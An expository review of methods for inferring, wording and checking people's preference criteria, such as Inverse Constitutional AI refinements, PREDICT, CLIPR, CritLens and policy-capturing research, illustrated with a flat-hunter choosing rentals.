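2. Apply each candidate to these choices one by one. In most runs, the software dropped a candidate if its coverage was below 2 per cent after 50 choices, or if its accuracy was below 55 per cent once it had applied to more than four.
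3. If a candidate's accuracy is between 55 and 65 per cent, show the language model some cases where it succeeded and some where it failed, and ask for a clearer and more general version. Test the new version in the same way.
4. Repeat until 50 criteria have passed.

The software then built a list of 30 criteria by repeatedly adding the one that most improved the majority vote on the training data. This procedure favors criteria that correct each other's mistakes over near-duplicates, which add little.

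On AlpacaEval, refinement led to broader criteria with exceptions. The original method produced narrow criteria such as preferring "more specific hashtags", while ICAI+ produced ones such as preferring concrete details unless the user had asked for brevity.

| How the criteria become a choice | Held-out accuracy, original criteria | Held-out accuracy, refined criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and picks | 64.5% | 65.5% |
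| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The language model judge picked the same response as the majority vote 73.4 per cent of the time with the original criteria and 78.4 per cent with the refined criteria. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

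Each pair had only two responses, so when the two executors disagreed, exactly one of them matched the person's choice. The averages imply that, with the original criteria, the judge was right and the majority wrong on about 15 pairs in 100, and the reverse on about 11. With refined criteria, the figures are about 11 and 10. So neither executor is close to the correct way to read the list, and even with refined criteria, about a fifth of the predictions depend on a decision rule that the list doesn't include.

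The single decision tree scored low partly for a mathematical reason. Clifford and colleagues proved that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote among d criteria, where d is odd. For 31 criteria, that is 32,768 end points, far too many for anyone to read or for software to learn from a few hundred choices. A small tree can represent a strict order of priority much more easily, so it may miss a pattern in which many weak reasons add up.

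The models disagreed even before the executor combined their votes. When two different models agreed that one of the original criteria applied to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured 72 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for repeated runs of the same model. Much of the gap seems to come from weak models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed on 80 per cent of these cases, but GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with the others on only 65 to 67 per cent. Refining the criteria barely changed overall agreement between models. A phrase like "clearer and more direct language" evidently leaves room for interpretation that a numerical threshold like "above £1,400" does not.

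These results suggest that a service helping one person should write down how that person's criteria combine. "Rule out anything above £1,400, then take the shortest commute" is a rule that two readers would apply the same way, and the flat-hunter can dispute either the criteria or their order.

### Other ways of finding the criteria

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for differences between the options before they consider anyone's choices. They convert each AI response in a pair into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. They use these differences to train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network trained to describe each difference using a few features and rebuild the difference from them. It learned 32 features for each dataset, about four of which were active for a typical pair.

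A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the answers correlate significantly with the feature. The last step uses the choices. For each feature, the researchers fit

P(the first response wins) = s(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

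where s is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model and β is the feature's weight. They include length because people often prefer longer answers, and they do not want every feature that accompanies length to look important.

Working in this order also shows which preferences a set of choices can reveal. If every flat on offer has a lift, the flat-hunter's choices cannot show whether she wants one. Movva and colleagues found that responses in the PRISM dataset differed mainly in style, tone and whether they gave an answer, while those in the Community Alignment dataset differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

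*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that acts on its current guess about a person's preferences and compares the result with what the person did. If the two differ, a language model revises the guess to explain the difference, up to three times for each example. It then splits the guess into parts, so that if one is wrong, the others can be kept. For example, "Write as if the events could happen, with emojis" becomes one preference for conditional expressions and another for emojis. Finally, the model compares each part with the person's other examples and scores each comparison from −2 (strongly contradicted) to 2 (strongly confirmed). It drops parts with an average score below 0.25.

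CLIPR, the system in Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, begins with a conversation with the user. It reads about ten sample tasks without answers, finds how the possible actions differ, and asks about any differences she has not already covered. It then writes numbered rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". As it works, it tracks how often its actions match what she wanted. If its accuracy falls unusually far below its past average, it may ask another question and rewrite the rules. It adopts the new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions since its last review.

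| Method | Data | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Seven datasets of choices between AI responses | A model trained only to predict the choices | 0.672, against 0.766 for the baseline (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
| PREDICT | Simulated people collecting objects on a small grid | A network trained to imitate their moves | Score of 1.40, against −0.01 for the baseline and 2.06 with the true preferences |
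| PREDICT | Summaries and emails for simulated people | CIPHER, which infers preferences in a single step | 0.78 against −0.58 for summaries, 1.10 against −0.04 for emails (scale of −2 to 2) |
| CLIPR | Three sets of household tasks with simulated people | The best of eight other methods on each set | 83.3% against 82.8%, 47.8% against 44.4%, 67.1% against 60.3% |
| CLIPR | 30 participants, kitchen tasks | GATE, which decides from the conversation itself, and CIPHER | 84.0% against 69.5% and 61.4% on familiar kinds of task |

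Preferences lose some predictive power when put into words. Movva and colleagues' features captured about two thirds of the purely predictive model's advantage over guessing. PREDICT did much better than CIPHER. Compared with a language model given the person's earlier examples, however, it did only as well on emails and worse on summaries. The shortfall came mostly from preferences about form. When a person wanted summaries in the style of a tweet, PREDICT tended to infer several related preferences, such as for hashtags and emojis, but miss the format itself. Giving the model both the earlier examples and the inferred preferences worked best, with scores of 1.32 for summaries and 1.64 for emails.

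Checking inferred preferences against other examples improved PREDICT's results modestly, by 1.6 to 7 per cent of the gap between knowing nothing about the preferences and knowing the true ones. Splitting the inferred preferences into parts did not clearly improve the writing, but it brought them closer to the true preferences and made the results vary less from run to run.

CLIPR's results support written rules more strongly. CLIPR asked questions similar to those of GATE, the interviewing method of Li and colleagues, but turned the answers into rules, and it did better on all three sets of simulated tasks. With real participants, it did significantly better than GATE on familiar kinds of task, but not on new kinds, where CLIPR reached 87.3 per cent and GATE 85.3 per cent. Hyk and Saisubramanian invented fixed preference profiles for the simulated people, so the simulated tests show that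 CLIPR can recover consistent preferences, but not that real people's preferences fit neatly into rules.

Of these methods, the sparse autoencoder needs the most data, and twenty choices are too few to train one. A service could learn the features from all its customers and then estimate only the weights for each person. Movva and colleagues tried this with the feature that people in Community Alignment disagreed on most, paragraphs versus bullet points. Using up to 16 conversations per person, they improved predictions of that person's other choices by about 1 per cent. Wojtowicz and colleagues took a similar approach in their study of films and moral dilemmas, and had a language model name the dimensions in advance.

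### Fluent explanations and their rivals

Language models write plausible reasons for almost any choice, but those reasons can be wrong. Clifford and colleagues ran the original method on PRISM with two language models. The list of criteria from DeepSeek v3.1 included understanding the user's concern, attending to relationships and staying in character. The list from GPT-4o-mini included inviting the user to elaborate, giving practical advice on cash flow and avoiding any mention of past recipe failures. On 400 held-out choices, the first list had an accuracy of 65.7 per cent and the second 66.0 per cent, a difference of about one choice. Someone who saw only one list could easily have taken it for the explanation of what people wanted.

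The researchers picked this pair because the scores were so close, so it shows that such rivals exist but not how common they are. There is another sign of the problem in PREDICT's grid, where the true preferences are known. The inferred and true preferences overlapped by 0.49 on average, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match), yet the system achieved 69 per cent of the improvement that knowing the true preferences would have brought.

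Asking people whether an explanation of their choices is right may not expose a wrong one, since people also invent reasons for their own choices. In Hyk and Saisubramanian's study, 29 of the 30 participants agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately, although the system had chosen wrongly in about one in six of the familiar tasks. Many descriptions are also loose enough to match a person's stated reason by chance. When Movva and colleagues compared their features with reasons that people had written for their own choices, at least one of the four active features matched the reason 60 per cent of the time, but at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features also matched it 33 per cent of the time.

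The basic test of proposed criteria is how well they predict choices that were held out when the criteria were proposed. In Clifford and colleagues' experiments, the majority vote with the original criteria was right on 69.5 per cent of the training choices but only 60.7 per cent of new ones, so nearly half of its apparent advantage over guessing disappeared. The test is weak for one person because there are so few choices to hold out. If the flat-hunter has made twenty choices and the service holds back five, one prediction changes the measured accuracy by 20 percentage points.

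A service should also generate rival lists, for example by using a different language model or a different sample of choices, and compare them on the same held-out data. The accuracy of two lists can differ by no more than the share of pairs on which their predictions differ. If they disagree on one pair in ten, twenty held-out choices will include about two that can help distinguish them. The service can learn more from the same number of choices by showing her only pairs on which the lists disagree. If it cannot find any such pairs among realistic flats, it can use either list to predict her choices, but it has no grounds for telling her that one of them is her reason.

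Changing one feature of an option tests a single criterion directly. Suppose one list includes "choose the shorter commute" and another includes "choose the newer building", and the closer flats have all been in newer buildings. The service can show her a pair she has already judged, but change the commute of the flat she picked from 20 minutes to 45 and keep everything else the same. If she still picks it, the commute probably didn't decide her original choice. If she switches, the commute matters to her, although the age of the building may matter too.

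A finding by Movva and colleagues shows why this is worth doing. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. After reading the conversations, the researchers concluded that sustainability had usually been irrelevant to the question. A general dislike of environmental advice would be surprising, because three quarters of the participants placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. To test the researchers' explanation, someone could add the same environmental advice to answers where it is relevant and to answers where it is not. If the explanation is right, the advice should lower the win rate only where it is irrelevant.

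Some attributes are hard to change without affecting something else. Cutting a response in half changes its content as well as its length, and a renter who sees an unusually cheap flat near her office may suspect something is wrong with it.

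## How people correct and refine the proposed criteria

When a service proposes a criterion to someone looking for a flat, she can reject it, reword it or add one of her own. Her correction is new evidence, which the service has to weigh against her choices when the two conflict.

### Weights to words

Wojtowicz and colleagues call the method behind their study of films and moral dilemmas *weights to words*. Before any participant chooses anything, five steps produce a list of candidate criteria for a whole domain, such as films:

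1. Software draws 100 pairs of options, some very similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes five reasons why people might pick each option in a pair. Its instructions ask for short, general tastes that would apply to other pairs too, such as being drawn to slow-building tension.
3. The model merges the 1,000 or so reasons into recurring themes, and condenses the most common ones into ten criteria. Each has a name and a description of its two ends. "Humor intensity", for example, runs from "not humorous" to "very humorous".
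4. For each criterion, the model compares options two at a time and picks the one with more of that quality. It makes each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and the software discards answers that change with the order. A Bradley–Terry model turns the remaining answers into a score for every option.
5. The software learns to calculate these scores from the 4,096 numbers that represent each option, so it can score new options without the language model.

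Inverse Constitutional AI derives its criteria from people's choices. Here the list contains a language model's predictions of what people care about, and a participant's choices affect only the weights. Someone who picks films for their music cannot express this through edits, because music is not among the ten criteria.

After each choice, two of the three groups saw sentences about the criteria on which the options differed most. Each sentence used one of five levels of wording, depending on how the chosen option compared with the rejected one. Picking a much quieter film over a thriller might produce "You aren't into action intensity", and for moral dilemmas the levels ran from "downplay" to "prioritize". One of the two groups could only affirm or remove a sentence, while the other could change its level.

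To combine choices with edits, the software looks for the weights θ that minimise

−Σ log s((2yₜ − 1) uₜ·θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The sum runs over the person's choices. For choice t, uₜ lists the differences between the two options on the ten criteria, so uₜ·θ is the first option's lead. As before, s turns a lead into a probability. The number yₜ is 1 if she picked the first option and 0 if she picked the second, so 2yₜ − 1 is 1 or −1 and reverses the lead when she picked the second. This part of the formula is large when the weights make her choices improbable.

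The middle term penalises large weights. ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term pulls the weights towards θ̄, the weights that her edits imply, with strength μ.

To calculate θ̄, the software gives each level a number: negative for dislikes, zero for indifference and positive for likes. For each criterion, it averages these numbers over every sentence she saw about it, counting removed sentences as zero. It then rescales the averages so that their overall size matches that of the weights fitted to her choices alone. Her edits therefore affect the balance between criteria but not the overall size of the weights, which reflects how consistently she chooses.

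Suppose the flat-hunter removes the sentence "You like balconies", which sets θ̄ to zero for balconies, but then keeps choosing the flat with a balcony from pairs that are otherwise identical. With a balcony counted as a difference of 1, μ = 1 and λ negligible, the fitted weight on balconies is 0.40 after one such choice, 1.63 after ten and 3.36 after a hundred. The model's probability that she will choose the flat with a balcony next time rises from 0.60 to 0.84 and then 0.97. Enough contrary choices will outweigh any edit, even if she removed the sentence because she had decided to stop paying for balconies.

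### What the edits added

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured held-out accuracy by leaving out one choice at a time.

The researchers used the group that saw no sentences to test the list itself. They compared the ten named criteria with ten random combinations of the 4,096 numbers. The named criteria were more accurate by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. Random combinations are a weak baseline, but the researchers also tried the ten combinations along which the options vary most, which a standard statistical method finds without naming anything. The named criteria did better than these on dilemmas but only about as well on films, so their gain over random combinations on films is little evidence that the names match people's reasons.

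In the other two groups, the researchers compared two sets of weights on the same ten criteria, one that used the edits and one that ignored them. They did this once with λ and μ tuned on other participants, and once with the values used during the experiment.

| Task and form of editing | Accuracy gain, tuned settings (points) | Accuracy gain, live settings (points) | Preference for the edited profile |
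|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | 2.3 | 1.1* | 0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7* | 0.1* | 1.07 |
| Films, five levels | 2.6 | 0.5* | 1.37 |

*Not statistically significant. The last column is an average on a six-point scale, where positive numbers favour the profile that used the edits.

People judged profiles from the live settings, so their approval should be compared with the accuracy figures from those settings. On films, the edits barely changed accuracy, yet people preferred the edited profile about twice as strongly as they did on dilemmas. Better predictions can therefore hardly explain why people liked the edited film profiles. The researchers suggest that people may find films easier to talk about, but four averages from two tasks cannot establish a general rule.

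Participants also rated one predicted choice from each model, and in all four cases they gave higher ratings to the model that used their edits. These ratings are another form of approval, because the person sees which film the software predicts she will pick and judges whether that sounds right. It is easier to get her to agree with a prediction than to predict her choice before she makes it.

Accepting a sentence can also add less information than it seems to, because the software chose that sentence based on the option she had just picked. If she accepts every sentence, θ̄ only summarizes her own choices, and the model counts the same evidence twice. She may agree with all the sentences, or she may be clicking through to reach the next film. A useful control would be a profile built by automatically accepting every proposed sentence. If people liked that profile as much as the edited one,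 the content of their corrections would explain little of their approval.

A service should therefore not treat a high approval rate as proof that it has found the right criteria. When a person removes or changes a criterion, that is more informative than an approval, because the person has to depart from what the service proposed.

### Objections that add a criterion

People can often say what is wrong with an option even if they could not have listed the criterion beforehand. *Critiquing* systems show an example, then use the user's objection to look for a better one. According to *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences* (2021), FindMe was the first recommender to work this way, combining browsing with criticism of the examples it retrieved.

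Such a system needs to remember earlier objections. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, illustrate this with a student who asks only for low rent. She also wants an unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university, but has not said so. These are four of the seven places on offer:

| Place | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
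|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| B | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| C | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
| D | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

A system without memory shows her A, and she objects that it is furnished. It moves to B, the most similar unfurnished place. She says B is too far away, so it moves to D, which is also an apartment. She says D is too expensive, so it goes back to B. It never shows her C, the place that suits her best. A system that adds each objection to a list of her preferences goes from A to B to C.

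Viappiani and colleagues record an objection as a penalty that other advantages can outweigh. If a user wants at least 30 square metres, a flat of 25 or less might receive a penalty of 1, with 0.2 taken off for each square metre above 25. A flat of 28 square metres would then have a penalty of 0.4 and could still rank first.

Users can object only to the options they are shown. Someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life may see only standard three-kilogram models and never think to mention weight. The researchers therefore added suggestions, which are options the user might like if she had a preference she had not yet stated. In a study with 40 people, suggestions improved the chance of finding the option they liked best by up to 78 per cent, for about the same effort.

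To find out which option people liked best, the researchers had them review all the options and choose again. This choice is better evidence than approval of a profile because people had to pick one option over all the others. But they had already used the tool by then, and any criteria it brought to mind could have influenced the final choice too.

A system has to interpret spoken objections before it can use them. In *It doesn't look good for a date* (2021), a diner complains that a restaurant "has a freaking band", and the system rewrites this as a preference for somewhere quieter. With one search method, using the rewritten preferences instead of the original complaints raised the share of correct top results by 124 per cent. The rewriting is still a guess, because the diner might object to the crowd that a band attracts, or to that kind of music, and would have to see the new wording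 to correct it.

People may also object to the order of the criteria. Visser, Hindriks and Jonker set out a formal dialogue for such cases in *Explaining Qualitative Preference Models*. Suppose a service has modelled the flat-hunter as putting rent strictly before commute, and she then picks a £1,350 flat over a £1,200 one. The service asks why, and she answers that the commute is shorter. If commute was missing from the model, the service adds it. If commute was already there but ranked below rent, the service asks about rent. She might reply that commute comes first, which reverses the order, or that rent is not one of her criteria, which removes it. If she says instead that the two rents are equally good to her, the service asks why, and may learn that she cares only whether the rent is below £1,400. The aim is a model that predicts her choice and explains it by the reason she gave.

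### Criteria drift

The people in these examples already have a preference and only need a prompt to state it. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, the criteria changed as people applied them. Most participants checked how well a language model had picked out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The researchers saw two kinds of change, both made by the same five of the nine participants.

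Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. In another case, two participants had the same written criterion against hashtags, and their different interpretations emerged only when they had to decide whether the model could list "Nike" if the tweet said "#Nike". One thought it should not list Nike at all, while the other wanted the name without the symbol.

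The participants may have changed "all" to "most" because they realised that their original standard was too strict for the task, or because the model kept failing to meet it. The observations are not enough to determine which, and some of the changed grades may just reflect inconsistency.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured that inconsistency directly. They had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea, taken from a published paper, appeared in both rounds, and participants did not know it would be repeated. Participants scored each idea on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

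The overall score of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on average, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the average may not have changed at all. Individual scores were much less stable. The researchers calculated that one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before they could confidently call it a real change of view. They also found no significant change in their estimates of how much each criterion contributed to the overall scores. These results look more like inconsistent scoring than the drift described in the paper's title.

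The two studies are compatible. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the same eight criteria, so nobody could add one, and the researchers could easily have missed small changes in the weights. But their result is a reason for caution when a person regrades something, because a service that rewrites its criteria after every changed answer will often be responding to noise.

### Tools for developing criteria

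In *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision*, Castañeda, Stec and colleagues (2025) encourage people to draft criteria, test them on examples and revise them before making an important decision, much as designers test prototypes. In their tool, InDecision, the user describes a decision and what she is looking for. A language model then invents eight options, including some that might not fit her description, and she has to narrow them down to three.

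The system proposes up to six criteria that might explain a user's selection. She rates their importance, deletes some and adds others. For each criterion she keeps, the system offers more specific meanings. If she is choosing graduate students and values "research acumen", she can say whether she means published work, research communication or experimental design. The system then generates eight more options that fit her criteria or challenge them, and the process repeats until she is satisfied.

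Eleven people helped develop the tool and tried it on real decisions of their own. They often thought of new criteria while looking at the options, but had forgotten most of them by the time they reached the screen for editing criteria. The researchers concluded that options and criteria should appear side by side. Some participants found ratings too limiting because their criteria depended on one another. Others had seen their decision as a choice between two things, and discovered options in between. These early observations do not show whether people made better decisions or later followed the criteria they had settled on.

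*CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses product reviews to find criteria missing from a proposed set. The user states a goal, and a language model drafts criteria with weights. The software splits the reviews into short passages, groups them by meaning and highlights the passages that no criterion covers. The user can select a group of these passages, and the language model proposes new criteria based on them.

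In one case study, a procurement executive was choosing printers for people working from home. The initial criteria covered 59.1 per cent of the passages. The executive selected 158 of the uncovered passages, found that many described clogged print heads, and added "printhead reliability" as a criterion. The printer in second place then moved to first. After 13 rounds of changes, the criteria covered 68.3 per cent of the passages and the top three printers had stopped changing.

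Another expert, choosing hotels for a business trip, deleted four criteria that no review mentioned, including a workspace in the room. Wu and colleagues describe such criteria as hallucinated, which seems too strong. A business traveller may need a desk even if no reviewer mentions one, although the system then has no evidence for comparing hotels on desks.

The scores are also less specific than their labels. To score a printer on printhead reliability, CritLens averages the overall star ratings of the reviews that contain relevant passages. A customer who gives a printer five stars but complains about its print head therefore raises the printer's score for printhead reliability. The researchers acknowledge this simplification and let users inspect the individual reviews.

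CritLens calculates weights from comparisons such as "location is three times as important as price". These comparisons can contradict one another. If A is twice as important as B, and B is three times as important as C, then A should be six times as important as C. The language model's comparisons met the usual standard of consistency in only 67 of 117 sets. The software made the other 50 consistent, but consistent weights can still be wrong for the user.

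Both case-study users had advised on the design of CritLens. Eight students also tried it, in sessions of about 55 minutes. They gave high ratings to adjusting the weights and tracing scores back to reviews. They were less happy with the keywords that label the groups of passages, and one said they could only guess what some of the keywords meant. The students rated how useful the tool felt, but the evaluation did not test whether the criteria they added would predict their choices or lead to purchases they were happier with.

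Sharma and Suchdev propose a simpler interface for agents that research a question on the web. Their experiment shows why readers can need one even when the agents agree on a recommendation. When they asked an OpenAI agent and an Anthropic agent to pay special attention to resilience, all nine reports that named a more resilient company chose Microsoft. But the OpenAI agent cited Microsoft's lower exposure to economic and advertising cycles, while the Anthropic agent relied on its credit ratings. A reader worried about the next recession might accept the first argument but consider the second irrelevant, since credit ratings concern debt repayment.

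Under the proposal, an agent would list the criteria it intends to use before starting, and the user could choose among them or revise them. The finished report would name the criterion behind each judgement and indicate whether the user or the agent had proposed it. Users could also save criteria for similar tasks. The experiment consisted of 36 agent runs with no users, so it cannot show whether people would find reviewing the criteria worth their time.

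### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers call the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements about cases *reflective equilibrium*. John Rawls introduced the term in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), building on Nelson Goodman's account of how people justify rules of logic. Goodman argued that we change a rule if it leads to a conclusion we are unwilling to accept, and reject a conclusion if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change.

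Rawls applied this method to justice. A person starts with her considered judgements, the ones she makes calmly, confidently and without a personal stake in the outcome, and looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she finds less credible on reflection, and she continues until her principles and judgements agree.

If the flat-hunter has accepted the criterion "nothing above £1,400" and then picks a flat at £1,450, she could raise the ceiling, or keep it and treat the pick as a lapse. Weights to words gives her no way to record that the pick was a lapse. She can edit the sentences, but her choices stay in the data and continue to influence the weights. Shankar and colleagues let people revise grades as well as criteria, which is closer to what Rawls described.

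Revising both the criteria and the grades is not enough. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Goodman would also allow a person to give up a judgement for the sake of a rule, but only if she finds the rule more credible than the judgement. This participant was following precedent, so the grades became more consistent but no longer recorded what the participant thought of the outputs.

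Rawls distinguished a narrow form of reflective equilibrium, in which a person makes her existing views consistent, from a wide form, in which she considers rival principles and the arguments for them. A service that shows one list of criteria supports only the narrow form. Showing two lists that predict her choices equally well would come closer to the wide form, because she would have to think about why she prefers one of them.

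The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that making one's judgements coherent does not justify them if they were prejudices to begin with. People with different starting points may also end up with different principles. This is a serious problem for a theory of justice, but it matters less when choosing a flat, since two renters don't need to agree. But the same renter might end up with different criteria depending on which ones the service showed her.

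### Discovering a criterion or planting one

Suppose the service tells the flat-hunter that natural light seems to matter to her. She agrees, and from then on she picks brighter flats. Natural light may already have been one of her criteria, or the service's suggestion may have made it one. Her agreement and her later choices would look the same in either case.

People can also adopt a new criterion because they learned a relevant fact, which differs from adopting one merely because a system suggested it. The executive who learned from reviews that print heads can clog presumably wanted a printer that worked.

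A question can also lead people to state a criterion they don't hold. Viappiani and colleagues describe what might happen if a system asked their student whether she wanted a room, a studio or an apartment. She has no preference among the three, but answers "apartment" because she knows that apartments are often unfurnished. The system records a preference for apartments and recommends B or D instead of the studio that suits her best.

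Planting, where the sentences create the preferences they describe, could account for some of the accuracy gains in Weights to Words. The paper tested predictions on choices from the same session in which people read the sentences. Someone who reads "You like humor intensity" after her third choice might pick funnier films for the rest of the session, and her edits would then predict choices they had helped cause. Because people were assigned to groups at random, the group that saw no sentences provides a partial check. If the other two groups followed the named criteria more closely, the sentences probably influenced them. But practice trials had already taught all the groups some of the criteria, so this comparison could understate the effect.

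An experiment designed for the purpose could work as follows:

1. Participants choose between pairs of flats before anyone mentions a criterion. The pairs include some that differ mainly in one attribute, such as natural light.
2. The software identifies a criterion that each person's choices support and a decoy that they do not. It then randomly assigns each person to see a sentence about the supported criterion, a sentence about the decoy, or no sentence. Those who see one can accept or reject it.
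3. Everyone chooses from new pairs, with no sentences on the screen, immediately afterwards and again some weeks later. A few pairs from the first step reappear, to measure ordinary inconsistency.
4. The researchers reveal which sentences were decoys, and ask people whether they want to keep them.

If the service discovers criteria, the supported criterion should already affect choices in the first step, and should continue to do so among people who saw no sentence. If it plants criteria, people who saw the decoy should start to follow it, and the others should not. Suppose the decoy is natural light. People who read about it pick the brighter flat in 50 per cent of test pairs before and 65 per cent after, while people who saw no sentence go from 50 to 53 per cent. The planting effect is the difference between the two increases, 15 − 3 = 12 percentage points.

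With 100 people in each group and ten test pairs per person before and after, random variation in their picks would give that estimate a margin of error of about 6 points, small enough for the effect to be clear. For one person, the margin would be more than 40 points. The experiment could therefore show how often a service plants criteria, but not whether the service has planted one in the flat-hunter.

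Another result from Zhang and colleagues illustrates why the group without a sentence is essential. They used a system that selected AI-generated ideas to match each participant's field, and adjusted it between the two rounds of ratings based on the first-round scores. The ideas it selected for the second round scored 0.29 points higher, but the score for the repeated idea, which had not changed, rose by 0.44. After the researchers corrected for this rise, no improvement remained. They suggest a further test with ideas selected to go against people's earlier ratings. The equivalent here would be to tell some people who prefer quiet streets that they seem to like lively ones, and see whether their choices change.

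If people accept decoys almost as often as supported criteria, a click on "agree" is very weak evidence that a criterion is really theirs. Some people probably would accept decoys, given the evidence of choice blindness, in which people defend choices they did not make. The answers in the final step would separate people who had merely gone along with a decoy from those who still wanted to use it after learning where it came from.

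A service cannot run this experiment on each customer, but it can take some precautions. It can ask the flat-hunter to describe her criteria in her own words before it shows her any. Castañeda and colleagues similarly suggest that people using InDecision might do better to criticise their own criteria before they see the AI's challenges. The service can also label every criterion with its origin, as Sharma and Suchdev propose. Finally, it can set aside some of the choices she made before it showed her any criteria and test each criterion she accepts on those choices, since its suggestions cannot have influenced them.

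## How well people can report the criteria they use

A service that asks the flat-hunter what matters to her before it proposes any criteria can't influence her answer by suggesting one, but it has to rely on her own account. Psychologists have compared such accounts with people's judgements since at least 1960, and they disagree about how much to trust the accounts.

### Policy capturing

Researchers usually use *policy capturing* to test how well people can report their criteria. As Hoffman did with clinical judgements, a researcher fits a weighted sum to a person's scores for many cases, such as 60 flats that vary in rent, commute and noise. The person then says how much each attribute mattered, often by dividing points among them. *Self-insight* is how closely the fitted and stated weights match. Both sets of weights must refer to the same range of flats, because an attribute's importance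 depends on how widely it varies among them.

When Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed research on judgement in 1971, they found that the weights people reported matched the fitted weights only in part. People typically seem to use fewer attributes than they say they do. The flat-hunter's results might look like this, with 100 points in each row:

| | Rent | Commute | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to her scores | 70 | 25 | 5 |
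| Her own report | 40 | 30 | 30 |

She knows that rent comes first, but she gives noise six times as many points as her scores imply. The correlation between the two rows is still 0.95, because a correlation ignores how evenly she spreads her points. But her report is wrong by an average of 20 points per attribute. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about her self-insight if they used different measures.

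Weights can also be the wrong way to describe a person's criteria. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic studied two stockbrokers who rated the growth potential of stocks using 11 factors. Even a perfect report of their weights would have left out their substantial use of what Hoffman called configurational rules, where one factor can change the meaning of another.

### The lens model

Many studies of this kind use the *lens model*, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed. It adds a real outcome to the comparison. For example, the flat-hunter might predict how satisfied she would be with each flat after a year, and a researcher might later find out how satisfied the tenants were. The researcher fits one weighted sum to her predictions and another to the outcomes, using the same attributes. The accuracy of her predictions is then

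r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

Here r is the correlation between her predictions and the outcomes. Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the attributes predicts the outcomes, and Rₛ measures how well a second weighted sum reproduces her predictions. G is the correlation between the two sums, which is high if her weights suit the task. C is the correlation between the errors of the two sums. It would be positive if daylight raised both her predictions and the tenants' satisfaction but the researcher had not recorded daylight.

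*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) averaged these figures over 259 tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgements. The means were 0.55 for r, 0.81 for G, 0.80 for Rₛ, 0.79 for Rₑ and 0.05 for C. G averaged 0.71 in tasks with more than three attributes and 0.88 in simpler ones. These averages come from a working paper. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ a little.

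None of these numbers measures self-insight, because the calculation doesn't include people's own reports of their weights. But Rₛ affects how much researchers can learn by comparing fitted weights with reported ones. An Rₛ of 0.80 means that a weighted sum accounts for 0.80², or 64 per cent, of the variation in someone's judgements. The rest could come from inconsistency, a different decision rule or attributes that the researcher left out. Each of these makes the fitted weights a less certain standard for judging a person's report.

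Karelaia and Hogarth also calculated that replacing each person's judgements with that person's weighted sum would raise the average correlation with the outcome from 0.55 to 0.64, because the formula applies the same weights every time. People's judgements therefore contain useful weights, but people apply them inconsistently. The exact averages are somewhat uncertain, because *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticises earlier reviews for failing to correct properly for problems such as measurement error.

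### Explanations from general theories

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued, more radically, that people have little access to the causes of their judgements and explain them with general theories about what should matter. If the flat-hunter says she picked a flat for its kitchen, she may only be applying the common belief that people like good kitchens. Her explanation will be correct if that belief happens to fit her case, but not if the real cause is something less obvious, such as the flat's position on the page.

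Research on *choice blindness* gives this view some support. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed that people will explain choices they did not make. A service could run a similar test by secretly swapping the flat she picked for the one she rejected, then asking why she had picked it. If she praised a balcony that only the rejected flat has, the balcony could not have been the reason for her choice.

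So a fluent, specific reason is not evidence that the person knows why she chose. But the result doesn't show that people invent reasons for choices nobody has swapped. They might remember their real reasons for those, and guess only when they have to explain a choice they didn't make.

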